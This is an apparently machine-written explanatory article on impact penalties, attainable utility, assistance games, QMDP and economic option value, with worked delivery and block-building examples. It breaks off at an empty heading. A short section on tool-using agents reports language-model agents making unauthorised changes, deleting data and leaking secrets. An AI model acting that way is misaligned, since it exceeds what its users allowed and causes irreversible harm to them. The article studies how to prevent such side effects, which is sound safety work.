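# Impact penalties and option value in assistants that learn human reward

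## Assistants, unknown rewards and side effects

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world or what it can still do there. Option value is the gain in expected return from being able to choose after learning something instead of before. Both give an agent reason to avoid irreversible actions, and both matter for AI systems that act for people whose wishes are not fully specified. However, the designer adds the penalty to a goal that is already fixed, whereas option value follows from calculating expected reward when the agent is uncertain about the goal and expects to learn more.

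In the usual starting example, an agent rewarded only for crossing a room may break furniture to get across as quickly as possible, as Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) point out in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The agent has not malfunctioned, because its reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, has a high number for the far side of the room and no term for the furniture.

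Adding a term for the furniture would protect only the furniture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which tells the same story with a vase, points out that the environment contains too many other things to list, such as electrical sockets and the walls of the room. If the objective covers only one aspect of a large environment, it is indifferent to the rest, so even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption. The paper also argues that such disruptions are likely to be bad on average, because the present state of the world may already reflect what people prefer.

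### States, values and attainable utility

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one and what the agent does. A state s is a full description of the world at one step, including details such as where the agent stands and whether the chair is whole. An action a is what the agent does at that step, and the available actions often include a no-op, which means doing nothing. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function R gives each state a number R(s). A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 twenty steps away counts for about 0.92 if γ is 0.996 and 0.12 if γ is 0.9.

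The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and then follows the policy. If the policy happens to be the best possible one for the reward function R, these sums become the highest expected return that the agent could still get for R from where it stands. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls this optimal value the attainable utility. With V_R and Q_R for the optimal values, and s′ for the next state,

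V_R(s) = max over a of Q_R(s, a), where Q_R(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected V_R(s′)).

An agent has an attainable utility even for reward functions it is not pursuing. A robot crossing a room could seat six people at the table if someone asked. If it breaks a chair on the way, its attainable utility for that job drops.

Turner and colleagues suggest that a negative side effect is one that reduces the potential value for the true, unknown reward function. Here, the term means a change that the task did not require and that lowers what anyone can still achieve for the human's true reward. Breaking a chair that the human was about to throw away does not count, and moving a chair hardly counts, since putting it back takes only a few steps. The proxy reward, which is the reward function that the designer wrote down, does not include these effects. Saving one step on the way across raises the discounted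 reward for arrival by a factor of 1/γ, which is a gain of 0.4 per cent at γ = 0.996. With no furniture in the proxy reward, that gain alone determines which route the assistant takes.

### The assistance game

One solution is to stop treating the written reward as the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. A parameter θ, drawn at random at the start, determines the reward function. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior distribution it was drawn from. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Later work calls the wider family of such models assistance games, and the robot the assistant.

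The assistant's task is to choose a policy π that maximises expected true reward. In the version that Turner and colleagues use, with 𝒟 for the prior, this is

ER(π) = expected value of Σ γ^i R_θ(s_i), with θ drawn from 𝒟,

where i counts the steps. The average runs over what the human might want as well as over what might happen. The assistant's objective stays the same throughout: reward for this human, whatever that turns out to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with coffee. A robot that watches a human in the morning should learn that the human desires coffee, and should not come to want coffee for itself. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes what should happen instead: the next day the robot makes the coffee while the person is still washing.

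In an example from the 2016 paper, a robot makes office supplies for a human who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If the mean of θ under the robot's beliefs is one half, either specialised batch has an expected reward of 45 and the mixed batch has 50. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore hedges by making 50 of each. It would switch to paperclips only if its mean for θ rose above 5/9.

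This hedging is not yet option value, because the robot acts once and learns nothing afterwards. The best it can do is act as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. If that average gives little weight to the furniture, the robot will break the furniture even though it is uncertain about the reward. An assistant has a reason to keep options open only when it can learn something between an early action and a later one.

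Assistance games are hard to solve, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single actor who cannot see part of the state. The reduced problem has one hidden state for each combination of world state and reward parameter. The proof also shows that the assistant needs only the current state and its current beliefs about θ to act optimally. But on the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell calls assistance games first and foremost an analytical tool, and says that current inference methods could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for the advanced systems that would pose a serious threat.

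### Uncertainty or a penalty

The second approach keeps the proxy reward and subtracts an impact penalty from it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the general form as U = u − μR, where u is the ordinary goal, R is a measure of impact (not a reward function) and μ is the penalty weight, which later work writes as λ. They want u to be bounded and R to be unbounded, so that a powerful system cannot offset an enormous impact with enormous success at its task.

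Impact is hard to define. Amodei and colleagues reject the naive measure, the distance between the present state and the initial one, because an agent penalized for that distance would resist every source of change, including the natural course of events and the actions of other people. It seems better to compare the world with a baseline, which is how things would have gone if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always passive, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) also warn in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if inaction would have led to a bad outcome, the agent may finish its task and then bring about that outcome to reduce its measured impact. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the best worked-out penalty of this kind, measures changes in attainable utility for a set of auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions that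 the agent uses only for measurement.

Each approach leaves the designer with a different problem. An assistant that is uncertain about human reward needs a prior that includes the true reward. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that if an order-following robot's model of human preferences omits something the person cares about, the robot goes on taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely. More observation does not help, because none of the robot's hypotheses include the missing feature. The main attraction of an impact penalty is that it requires no list of plausible human goals. However, it may penalise welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones, and Amodei and colleagues note that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. The two approaches also seem compatible, since Hadfield-Menell's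 thesis models alignment as an assistance game and identifies impact minimisation as one theoretical remedy for an agent that optimises an incomplete proxy too hard.

Research on assistants that learn rewards and research on side effects developed at about the same time. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appeared in June 2016. It kept the idea of inferring a reward function from behaviour from inverse reinforcement learning, and added a human who has a reason to teach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same month, lists both reward uncertainty and an "impact regularizer" as possible answers to side effects. Work on impact measures increased from about 2017 with a paper by Armstrong and Levinstein (the manuscript is dated 2015), whose baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. One of their proposed measures is how much switching on the AI changes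 expected utility across a large set of utility functions. This is close to AUP, but AUP is based on what the agent could achieve rather than on how the world is expected to turn out. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, a penalty for making states harder to reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published AUP in 2020, and two years later Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli used an assistance game to state the problem that such penalties are supposed to solve.

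### Two small test worlds

Much of the evidence about AUP comes from gridworlds, which are boards of a few dozen cells where an agent moves one cell at a time. Two of them come up repeatedly below.

In Options, which Leike and colleagues introduced, a crate stands on the direct route to a goal cell. When the agent steps onto the crate's cell, it pushes the crate one cell further, if that cell is free. The short route pushes the crate down into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. The agent sees a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. A hidden performance function, which represents what the designer wants, subtracts a further 10 if the crate ends in a corner and 5 if it ends against a wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this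 world, reports that the short route earns 45 in visible reward but only 35 in true performance because of the corner penalty, while the longer route earns 43 in both.

Attainable utility captures the difference between the routes without any hidden penalty. For example, a reward function could give 1 at every step on which the crate is in its original cell, with γ = 0.996 and a world that runs forever. The attainable utility is then 1/(1 − γ) = 250 while the crate is untouched. It is about 244 after a push to the right, if the agent needs six steps to walk round and push the crate back, and 0 when the crate is in the corner.

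Damage, which Turner takes from a 2018 paper by Leech and colleagues, replaces the crate with a person who paces left and right. The agent must reach the goal without bumping into the person. A bump removes the person from the grid.

Turner's experiments use both worlds with simpler numbers. The agent can move in four directions or take the no-op, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Reaching the goal earns 1, and the side effect subtracts 2 from a score that the agent doesn't observe. An ordinary reinforcement learner heads straight for the goal in both worlds, pushing the crate into the corner in one and bumping into the person in the other. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal in Turner's thesis, but it continues in the 2022 paper, so an agent standing on the goal collects the reward at every step. This changes how much a given penalty weight can restrain the agent.

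The two scoring rules also rank idleness differently. Under Turner's rule, an agent that stands still scores 0 and one that succeeds carelessly scores −1. Under the rule of Leike and colleagues, an agent that stands still for a full 100-step episode loses 100 points, while one that succeeds carelessly still earns 35. How cautious an agent should be in Options therefore depends partly on which rule one accepts. Leike and colleagues present their gridworlds as minimal checks, since an algorithm that fails in them is unlikely to be safe in harder environments. Passing is much weaker evidence about an algorithm's safety.

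### Side effects in tool-using agents

Language-model agents that handle email, calendars and files now produce side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 such tasks, in which 15.2 per cent of runs included a change that the user had not authorised. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8 per cent, and a check on task success alone would have passed them. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests on which the agent should have asked first; on unambiguous tasks, the share among successful runs was 4.1 per cent. The benchmark counts breaches of authorisation and does not measure harm, but some breaches cannot be repaired. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, class a tool call as destructive if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email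 counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. Among the 207 incidents and exploits collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 39 per cent involved deletion and 17 per cent leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys, a disclosure that no later correction can undo.

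## Choosing an action just before the human reveals the reward

In the simplest version of this problem, the human has a fixed reward function that the assistant doesn't know at first. The assistant takes one action, the human's next action fully reveals the reward function, and the assistant acts optimally for it from then on. In practice, human actions often fit several reward functions, and the information may come much later. But this simple case still shows why waiting can beat both a risky action and a safe one.

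### Averaging over the possible rewards

The problem is easiest to solve backwards from the moment the human reveals the reward. Turner and colleagues prove that, once the human has stated the reward function, the assistant can do no better than follow an optimal policy for it. The proof is short because, in their model, the human states a reward function only if it is the true one. If the human could misspeak or lie, the assistant would still have to consider other reward functions, and the proof would fail.

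Now take one step back. Write V_θ and Q_θ for the optimal values under the reward function R_θ, and P(θ) for the prior probability of θ. If the assistant takes action a in state s, it earns R_θ(s, a), arrives in some state s′, learns θ, and can then earn V_θ(s′). Its expected return is therefore

Σ over θ of P(θ) × [R_θ(s, a) + γ × (expected V_θ(s′))].

The expression in square brackets is Q_θ(s, a), the action value for an assistant that knows θ. So the sum is the average of Q_θ over the prior, and the assistant should choose the action with the highest average. This problem is much easier than a general assistance game, because an ordinary planner can compute Q_θ for each candidate reward as if it were the known goal, and the assistant can then average the results.

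Here the assistant finds the maximum value for each θ before averaging over θ. Each V_θ(s′) assumes the best behaviour for that θ, so the plan can differ depending on whether the human wants only speed or also cares about the furniture. An assistant that never learns θ, like the robot that made office supplies, cannot do better than one that does, because the informed assistant could always ignore the information and follow the same plan.

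The rule becomes simpler if reward depends only on the state, as it does in the model of Turner and colleagues. The present reward R_θ(s) is then the same for every action, and the discount factor multiplies the remaining term by the same amount for every action, so neither affects the choice. The choice depends only on expected attainable utility, which is the attainable utility of the next state averaged over the prior.

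The attainable utility of the next state includes the reward for being in it, so maximising it does more than preserve abilities. POWER, the normalised measure that Turner and colleagues use, leaves that reward out. If the human reveals the reward at the next step, their formula for expected return has separate terms for the average reward of the present state, the average reward of the next state, and the next state's POWER. An assistant that maximised POWER alone would ignore the next state's average reward, and so would give an action no credit for completing the task at once.

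### A delivery with a vase in the way

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a room and a vase stands on the direct route. Under reward A, the human cares only about speed. Under reward B, the human also wants the vase intact. The robot can take the direct route, which breaks the vase and returns 10 under A but 0 under B. It can take a detour, which is slower and returns 8 under either reward. Or it can take the no-op and wait one step, after which the human reveals the reward. Delivery ends the task, so the robot can't repair the vase afterwards or swap a slow delivery for a fast one.

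With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that waits then takes the shortcut under A and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under B it takes the detour and gets 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Let q be the probability of A.

| Action now | Return under A | Return under B | Average at q = 0.5 | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 5 | q is above 0.88 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 8 | q is below 0.44 |
| Wait | 9 | 7.2 | 8.1 | q is between 0.44 and 0.88 |

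At even odds the robot should wait, but the advantage is only 0.1. On average, the shortcut is worth 10q, the detour 8, and waiting 9q + 7.2(1 − q), which is 7.2 + 1.8q. Waiting therefore beats the detour when q is above 4/9 and beats the shortcut when q is below 36/41. If the robot couldn't wait, it would switch from the detour to the shortcut as q rises past 0.8. Waiting helps most at q = 0.8, where it is worth 8.64 and either delivery is worth 8.

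Waiting is never the best action for a robot that knows the reward, because the shortcut is better under A and the detour is better under B. When the robot is unsure, waiting can have the highest expected return because it does fairly well in both cases. At q = 0.6, a robot that acted on the most probable reward would take the shortcut for an expected return of 6, when waiting would give 8.28.

The rule also differs from caution. A robot that maximized its worst-case reward would take the detour, which guarantees 8, whereas waiting could return as little as 7.2. The detour causes no side effect, since the vase survives, but it gives up the 2 extra points that the shortcut would earn under A. That possible gain makes waiting attractive at even odds.

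Suppose that breaking the vase returned −100 under B instead of 0. At even odds, waiting would still be worth 8.1, because a robot that knows B never takes the shortcut, and the detour would still be worth 8. The lower limit for q would stay at 0.44, but the upper limit would rise from 0.88 to 0.99, so the robot would need to be much surer of A before breaking the vase.

Whether the robot should wait depends heavily on the discount factor. At even odds, waiting is worth 9γ, so it beats the detour only if γ is above 8/9. The example's γ is just above this threshold. With γ = 0.996, the value in Turner's gridworld experiments, a step of delay reduces the reward's value so little that the robot should wait whenever q is between about 0.02 and 0.995.

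These returns depend on the action, but the example also works with rewards on states. The starting state has zero reward, and the reward comes in the state where the robot has just delivered the parcel. To offset the extra step of discounting, the fast delivery is worth 10/0.9, or about 11.1, under A, and the slow delivery is worth about 8.9 under both rewards. At even odds, expected attainable utility is about 5.6 after the shortcut, 8.9 after the detour and 9 after waiting. Multiplying by 0.9 gives the averages in the table.

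POWER ranks the actions differently. The robot can earn no more reward after a delivery, so both delivered states have a POWER of 0, while the state after waiting has a POWER of 1 at even odds. A robot that maximised POWER alone would wait even at q = 0.95, where the shortcut is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 8.91.

### The QMDP approximation

The rule of averaging Q-values is older than assistance games. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, proposed it as a fast approximation for POMDPs, under the name QMDP. A planner solves the problem as if it could see the hidden state, and then weights the resulting action values by its current beliefs:

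Q_MDP(b, a) = Σ over hidden states x of b(x) × Q(x, a),

where b(x) is the probability that the planner gives to x. If the human's reward parameter is the only thing hidden, the formula is the same as the one-step rule.

The QMDP approximation assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) extend it to games with a human and a robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They call the assumption optimistic and say it is rarely tight for typical POMDPs, but they also identify a class of assistance games in which it is exact, because the human's choice of action reveals the goal within a single step. QMDP is exact in this section's case for the same reason.

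The known flaw of QMDP is that it never gives up reward to gain information. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) points out that every action in a POMDP both changes the world and provides information. QMDP counts only the change in the world, since it assumes that complete information will arrive whatever the agent does. If two actions have the same effect on the world, but one also answers a question and earns slightly less reward, QMDP always prefers the other.

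QMDP does badly in a version of the delivery example where the human reveals the reward only if the robot asks. Asking takes one step and reduces the reward by 0.05. At even odds, asking is worth 8.1 − 0.05 = 8.05, slightly better than the detour's 8. Waiting silently is worth at most 0.9 × 8.05, or about 7.2, because the robot would still have to ask afterwards. But QMDP assumes that the answer will come anyway, so it values silence at 8.1 and asking at 8.05. The robot therefore waits, learns nothing and faces the same calculation at the next step, so it never delivers the parcel.

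In the original example, the human will reveal the reward at the next step even if the robot has already broken the vase, so waiting doesn't help the robot learn it. Waiting is valuable only because both deliveries will still be available when the robot learns the reward. The one-step rule can therefore give an assistant a reason to keep options open, but not a reason to ask about the reward.

### Option value in economics

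Economists made much the same argument about wild land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied whether to build on land when building is irreversible and its future consequences are uncertain. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the problem with two periods. In the first, a planner either develops a tract of land or preserves it. By the second, the planner may have learned what preservation is worth. The planner can still develop the land if it was preserved, but cannot undo earlier development.

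In their notation, V̂(0) is the expected value of preserving the land now if the planner will learn before the second decision, and V*(0) is the expected value of preserving it now if the planner will not. Option value is the difference,

V̂(0) − V*(0).

Both terms assume preservation in the first period, so Fisher and Hanemann describe option value as a conditional value of information. They use Jensen's inequality to show that it is never negative, because the average of the best outcomes is at least as high as the best average outcome. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion. Economists often call this quantity quasi-option value, partly because an older concept of option value does depend on risk aversion.

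In the delivery example, waiting corresponds to preservation, and delivering by either route corresponds to development. At even odds, waiting is worth 8.1 if the robot expects to learn the reward. If the robot waited and learned nothing, it would take the detour one step later, for 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The quasi-option value is therefore 8.1 − 7.2 = 0.9. Below, "option value" means quasi-option value unless qualified.

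Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example about a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Preserving its habitat might lead to a cheaper variety of corn, but they assume only a 25 per cent chance of any benefit. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, yet the option value is still $0.328 billion. A planner should develop the land only if the immediate benefit of development exceeds that of preservation by more than the option value. A planner who ignores the chance of learning would develop it for any positive difference.

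Quasi-option value can also correct the decisions of a planner who acts as if no information were coming. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on development, one that exists only in the planner's calculation. A robot that ignored the coming revelation would compare 7.2 for waiting with 8 for delivering now, and would take the detour. If it subtracts a tax of 0.9 from immediate delivery, it compares 7.2 with 7.1 and waits. However, finding the right size for the tax requires solving the decision problem with learning included. Fisher and Hanemann agree with a critic, A. Myrick Freeman, that quasi-option value is a product of a proper decision analysis rather than an input to it. If a planner already averages Q-values, adding the tax would count the value of learning twice.

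Acting immediately can be right even when the option value is positive. Arrow and Fisher said explicitly that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Freeman had confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. At q = 0.95, for example, learning would raise the value of waiting from 8.55 to 8.91, a quasi-option value of 0.36, but the robot should still take the shortcut because it is worth 9.5.

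### What it is worth to be able to wait

Firms face a similar choice when they invest. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most investment spending is largely irreversible but can be delayed while the firm waits for information about prices, costs and markets. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define the value of being able to wait in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, restates it as the best value available to someone who can either act now or learn more and act later, minus the best value available to someone who must act now or never.

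At even odds, the robot can achieve a value of at most 8.1 if it is allowed to wait. If it had to deliver now or never, it would take the detour for 8. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is therefore 0.1, while the quasi-option value is 0.9. Traeger explains that the two values differ in what is held fixed. Quasi-option value is what learning adds when the delay is taken as given, whereas the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from being allowed to delay when learning is taken as given.

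| Probability of A | Wait without learning | Wait and learn | Best delivery now | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.2 | 7.65 | 8 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 8.64 | 8 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 8.55 | 8.91 | 9.5 | 0.36 | 0 |

Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from delay if nothing is learned. Here the quasi-option value is 0.9 and postponement reduces 8 to 7.2, a loss of 0.8, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. When the loss from delay is greater than the quasi-option value, as at q = 0.25, the robot doesn't wait, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0 rather than negative.

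Mensink and Requate were correcting Fisher's earlier claim that the two measures are equivalent. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, trace the disagreement to what the uninformed decision maker would do. The measures can coincide if that person would wait anyway, but they differ if that person would go ahead at once, as the robot would. Traeger gives a simple example in which the measures agree. A project costs 1 and pays either 2 or 0 with equal probability. Investing now has an expected net value of 0, as does investing later without learning. With learning, the investor invests only if the project is good, so the expected gain is half the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, both measures equal 0.45.

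The robot can choose an action using only the average of Q-values, without calculating the quasi-option value or the Dixit–Pindyck value. The quasi-option value measures how much of the value of waiting depends on the human revealing the reward. At even odds, waiting is better only because of that revelation. Without it, waiting would be worth 0.8 less than the detour. The Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much the robot would lose if it could not wait, which is only 0.1.

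### When learning depends on the action

The result that learning favours delay depends on Arrow and Fisher's assumption that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which development produces the information. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If only development can provide the information, the prospect of learning is a reason for some development. Fisher and Hanemann think this case is less common in environmental decisions, because a biologist can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone building on its habitat.

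Like QMDP, the one-step rule also assumes that what the robot learns doesn't depend on what it does. This is safe if the human is about to speak anyway. But if the human notices the vase only when the robot starts moving towards it, the robot learns nothing by waiting by the door. It may do better to take a reversible step, such as moving slowly towards the shortcut where the human can see it, but the rule doesn't account for that advantage.

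The size of the irreversible step can also matter. Fisher and Hanemann prove that the prospect of learning never makes full development more attractive, but their planner can only develop everything or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some conclusions about option value need modifying if the planner can choose any level of development in between. The average-Q rule still gives the right answer here if the human reveals the reward at the next step whatever the agent does. But the simpler rule, that an agent should do less now if it expects to learn, no longer holds in general.

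### Preferring a larger menu

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps started with a person who likes to keep options open and asked what uncertainty would explain that preference, rather than starting with uncertainty and deriving a reason to keep options open. The person chooses a menu now and will choose one item from it later.

If people knew exactly what they would want later, a menu would be worth as much as its best item, and adding a worse item would not improve it. When they are uncertain, an item that is worse on average can add value. In the delivery example, with even odds and ignoring losses from delay, a menu with only the shortcut is worth 5, one with only the detour is worth 8, and one with both is worth 9. The shortcut adds 1 even though it is much worse on average, because it is the better item if the reward turns out to be A.

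Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one contained in it. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. For a consistent ranking of menus made from finitely many items, these assumptions are enough to show that the person behaves as if adding up, over a set of possible future tastes, the value of the best item for each taste:

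value of menu M = Σ over tastes k of (the highest u_k(x) for any item x in M).

The average of V_θ has the same form, with possible human rewards in place of tastes and each reward's probability absorbed into u_k. The probabilities therefore cannot be recovered from the ranking of menus, because a likely taste that matters little gives the same ranking as an unlikely one that matters a great deal. Observers could see that an assistant values flexibility without being able to infer its prior from this, and in the delivery example the prior determines whether the robot should wait.

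## What one human action can reveal

The one-step rule of averaging Q-values is exact only if the human's next action fully reveals the reward. But people rarely act to announce their goals. They carry a cup to the table, push a robot's arm aside or switch the robot off, and the robot has to infer their goals from these actions. How much it can infer depends on what else the person could have done and how they chose.

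### Updating on a noisily rational choice

Researchers usually assume that the human is noisily rational, which means that the human makes mistakes but is more likely to take better actions. In state s, a human with reward θ takes action a with probability

P(a | θ) = exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ over actions a′ of exp(β Q_θ(s, a′)),

where β measures how rational the human is. At β = 0 the human picks at random. If there are two actions and their values differ by 1, the human picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time at β = 5. In the limit of very large β, the human always picks a best action, and chooses evenly if several tie. After seeing the action, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

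P(θ | a) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) / Σ over θ′ of P(θ′) × P(a | θ′).

An action is therefore informative only if its probability differs from one reward function to another.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same kind of update covers many kinds of behaviour, including demonstrations, spoken instructions and physical corrections. Its main version scores whole courses of behaviour by reward, with the Q-value form mentioned as a variant. To use the update, a designer has to specify which options the person was choosing from. When someone switches a robot off, for example, the other option was to do nothing, so the robot can infer that the person preferred a halt to whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may get an unstated set of options wrong, and the robot would then draw the wrong conclusion.

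Even a perfectly rational choice is usually consistent with several reward functions. It rules out only those under which another option would have been better. In Jeon and colleagues' example gridworld, the reward has three unknown weights, for avoiding a rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. If a person prefers a route around the rug to one across it, and both end at the goal, the robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal. A full demonstration rules out more reward functions, because the person could have walked anywhere, but many combinations of weights still fit it.

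Like the order-following robot in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a robot that uses this update can go wrong if the true reward is not among its candidates. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues find the same problem in robots that learn from physical corrections (*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, 2018).

### The inference ceiling

It is tempting to blame the remaining uncertainty on human error, in which case a more careful human would remove it. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this is wrong for a robot that assumes the human acts as if alone. Suppose there are two candidate goals, and every action that is best under the true goal is also best under the other one. Let k be the number of best actions under the true goal and m the number under the other. A perfectly rational human takes a given one of these shared actions with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. If the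 robot's prior for the true goal is b, Bayes' rule gives a belief of

mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

This ceiling is below 1 if the robot was unsure to begin with. If k and m are equal, the robot's belief doesn't change. A higher β brings the belief closer to the ceiling but not past it. Lazarski and Fisac extend the result to any number of goals. The robot stays unsure whenever the observed action is best under more than one of them.

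In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, one low and one tall, and only the human knows which. The human doesn't mind where the structure stands or which way it faces, so the robot learns nothing from where the first block goes. The robot then puts a second block on top of the first, which is right for both shapes. To finish, the low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

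A human who wants the low shape has one best action, placing a block at the side, so k = 1. A human who wants the tall shape can start with either placement, so m = 2. The ceiling on the robot's belief in the low shape is therefore 2b/(1 + b). With a prior of b = 0.2, a block at the side raises that belief only to 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. The robot still assigns the tall shape twice the probability of the low one, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape.

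The human can't prevent this by doing something else. If the human puts a block on top, the robot becomes sure that the human wants the tall shape and adds the missing block at the side. Both actions lead to the tall shape, and this holds for any prior below one third.

### Actions chosen to inform

The robot in this example treats the human as someone working alone. But a person who knows that the robot is watching may choose an action partly for what the robot will learn from it. Cognitive scientists call this behaviour pedagogic and an interpretation that allows for it pragmatic. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, brought the idea into assistance games and suggested that robots could take part in the fast, strong inferences that people draw from one another.

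Lazarski and Fisac build it up from four models, each of which reasons about the one before:

1. The literal human picks actions as if no robot were present, using the noisily rational rule.
2. The literal robot assumes a literal human, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and responds with some noise of its own.
3. The teaching human works out how the literal robot would respond to each action, and favours actions that lead to good responses.
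4. The pragmatic robot assumes a teaching human, updates its beliefs on that basis, and takes the action with the highest expected value.

Only the pragmatic robot actually operates. It simulates the other three in order to decide how to interpret what the real human does.

The block example shows how this breaks the tie. Here the low shape has a prior probability of 0.2, and the simulated literal robot has a rationality of 1. After a block at the side, this robot assigns the low shape a probability of 0.33 and adds another block at the side about 34 per cent of the time. After a block on top, it assigns the tall shape a probability of 1 and mistakenly adds a second block on top only about 12 per cent of the time. These probabilities give the teaching human's two actions the following expected rewards.

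| What the human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A literal human who wants the tall shape has no reason to prefer either action. A teaching human who wants it prefers to put the block at the top, because the literal robot is then less likely to spoil the shape. Each goal now has its own best action, so a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side infers that the human wants the low shape and adds the other side block to complete it. If the human's rationality is 10, this inference raises the robot's belief in the low shape from 0.2 to about 0.95. The belief approaches 1 as rationality increases.

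However, the tie breaks only because the simulated robot makes mistakes. If it always took its best action, it would complete the tall shape after either placement, and the teaching human would be indifferent again. Raising the simulated robot's rationality from 1 to 10 shrinks the top block's advantage from 0.44 to about 0.0025, so the human would have to be about 170 times as rational to send an equally clear signal. Lazarski and Fisac show that if the prior for the low shape is below one third, the rationality required of the human grows exponentially with that of the simulated robot. They avoid the problem by keeping the simulated robot noisy and letting the human's rationality go to infinity, where even a tiny advantage decides the choice.

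One human action reveals the goal with no loss of reward if the game meets two conditions. First, each goal must have at least one action that is best for a teaching human, and no action may be best for two goals. Second, after the human takes the informative action, the pair must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in such games a perfectly rational teaching human and pragmatic robot play optimally over the whole game, not just one step, so further levels of reasoning would not improve their play. The block task qualifies because the pair can earn the full reward of 2 for either shape.

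Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm checks both conditions. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, so it takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal. If one action would have to stand for several goals, the algorithm reports failure, and they leave that case to future work.

Their experiments are calculations in the two-shape task, and the results confirm the algebra. With a prior of 0.01 for the low shape, the literal robot's belief in that shape can't rise above about 0.02, but the pragmatic robot's belief approaches 1 if the human is rational enough. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether a person who wanted the tall shape would start with the top block.

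### When the human is not teaching

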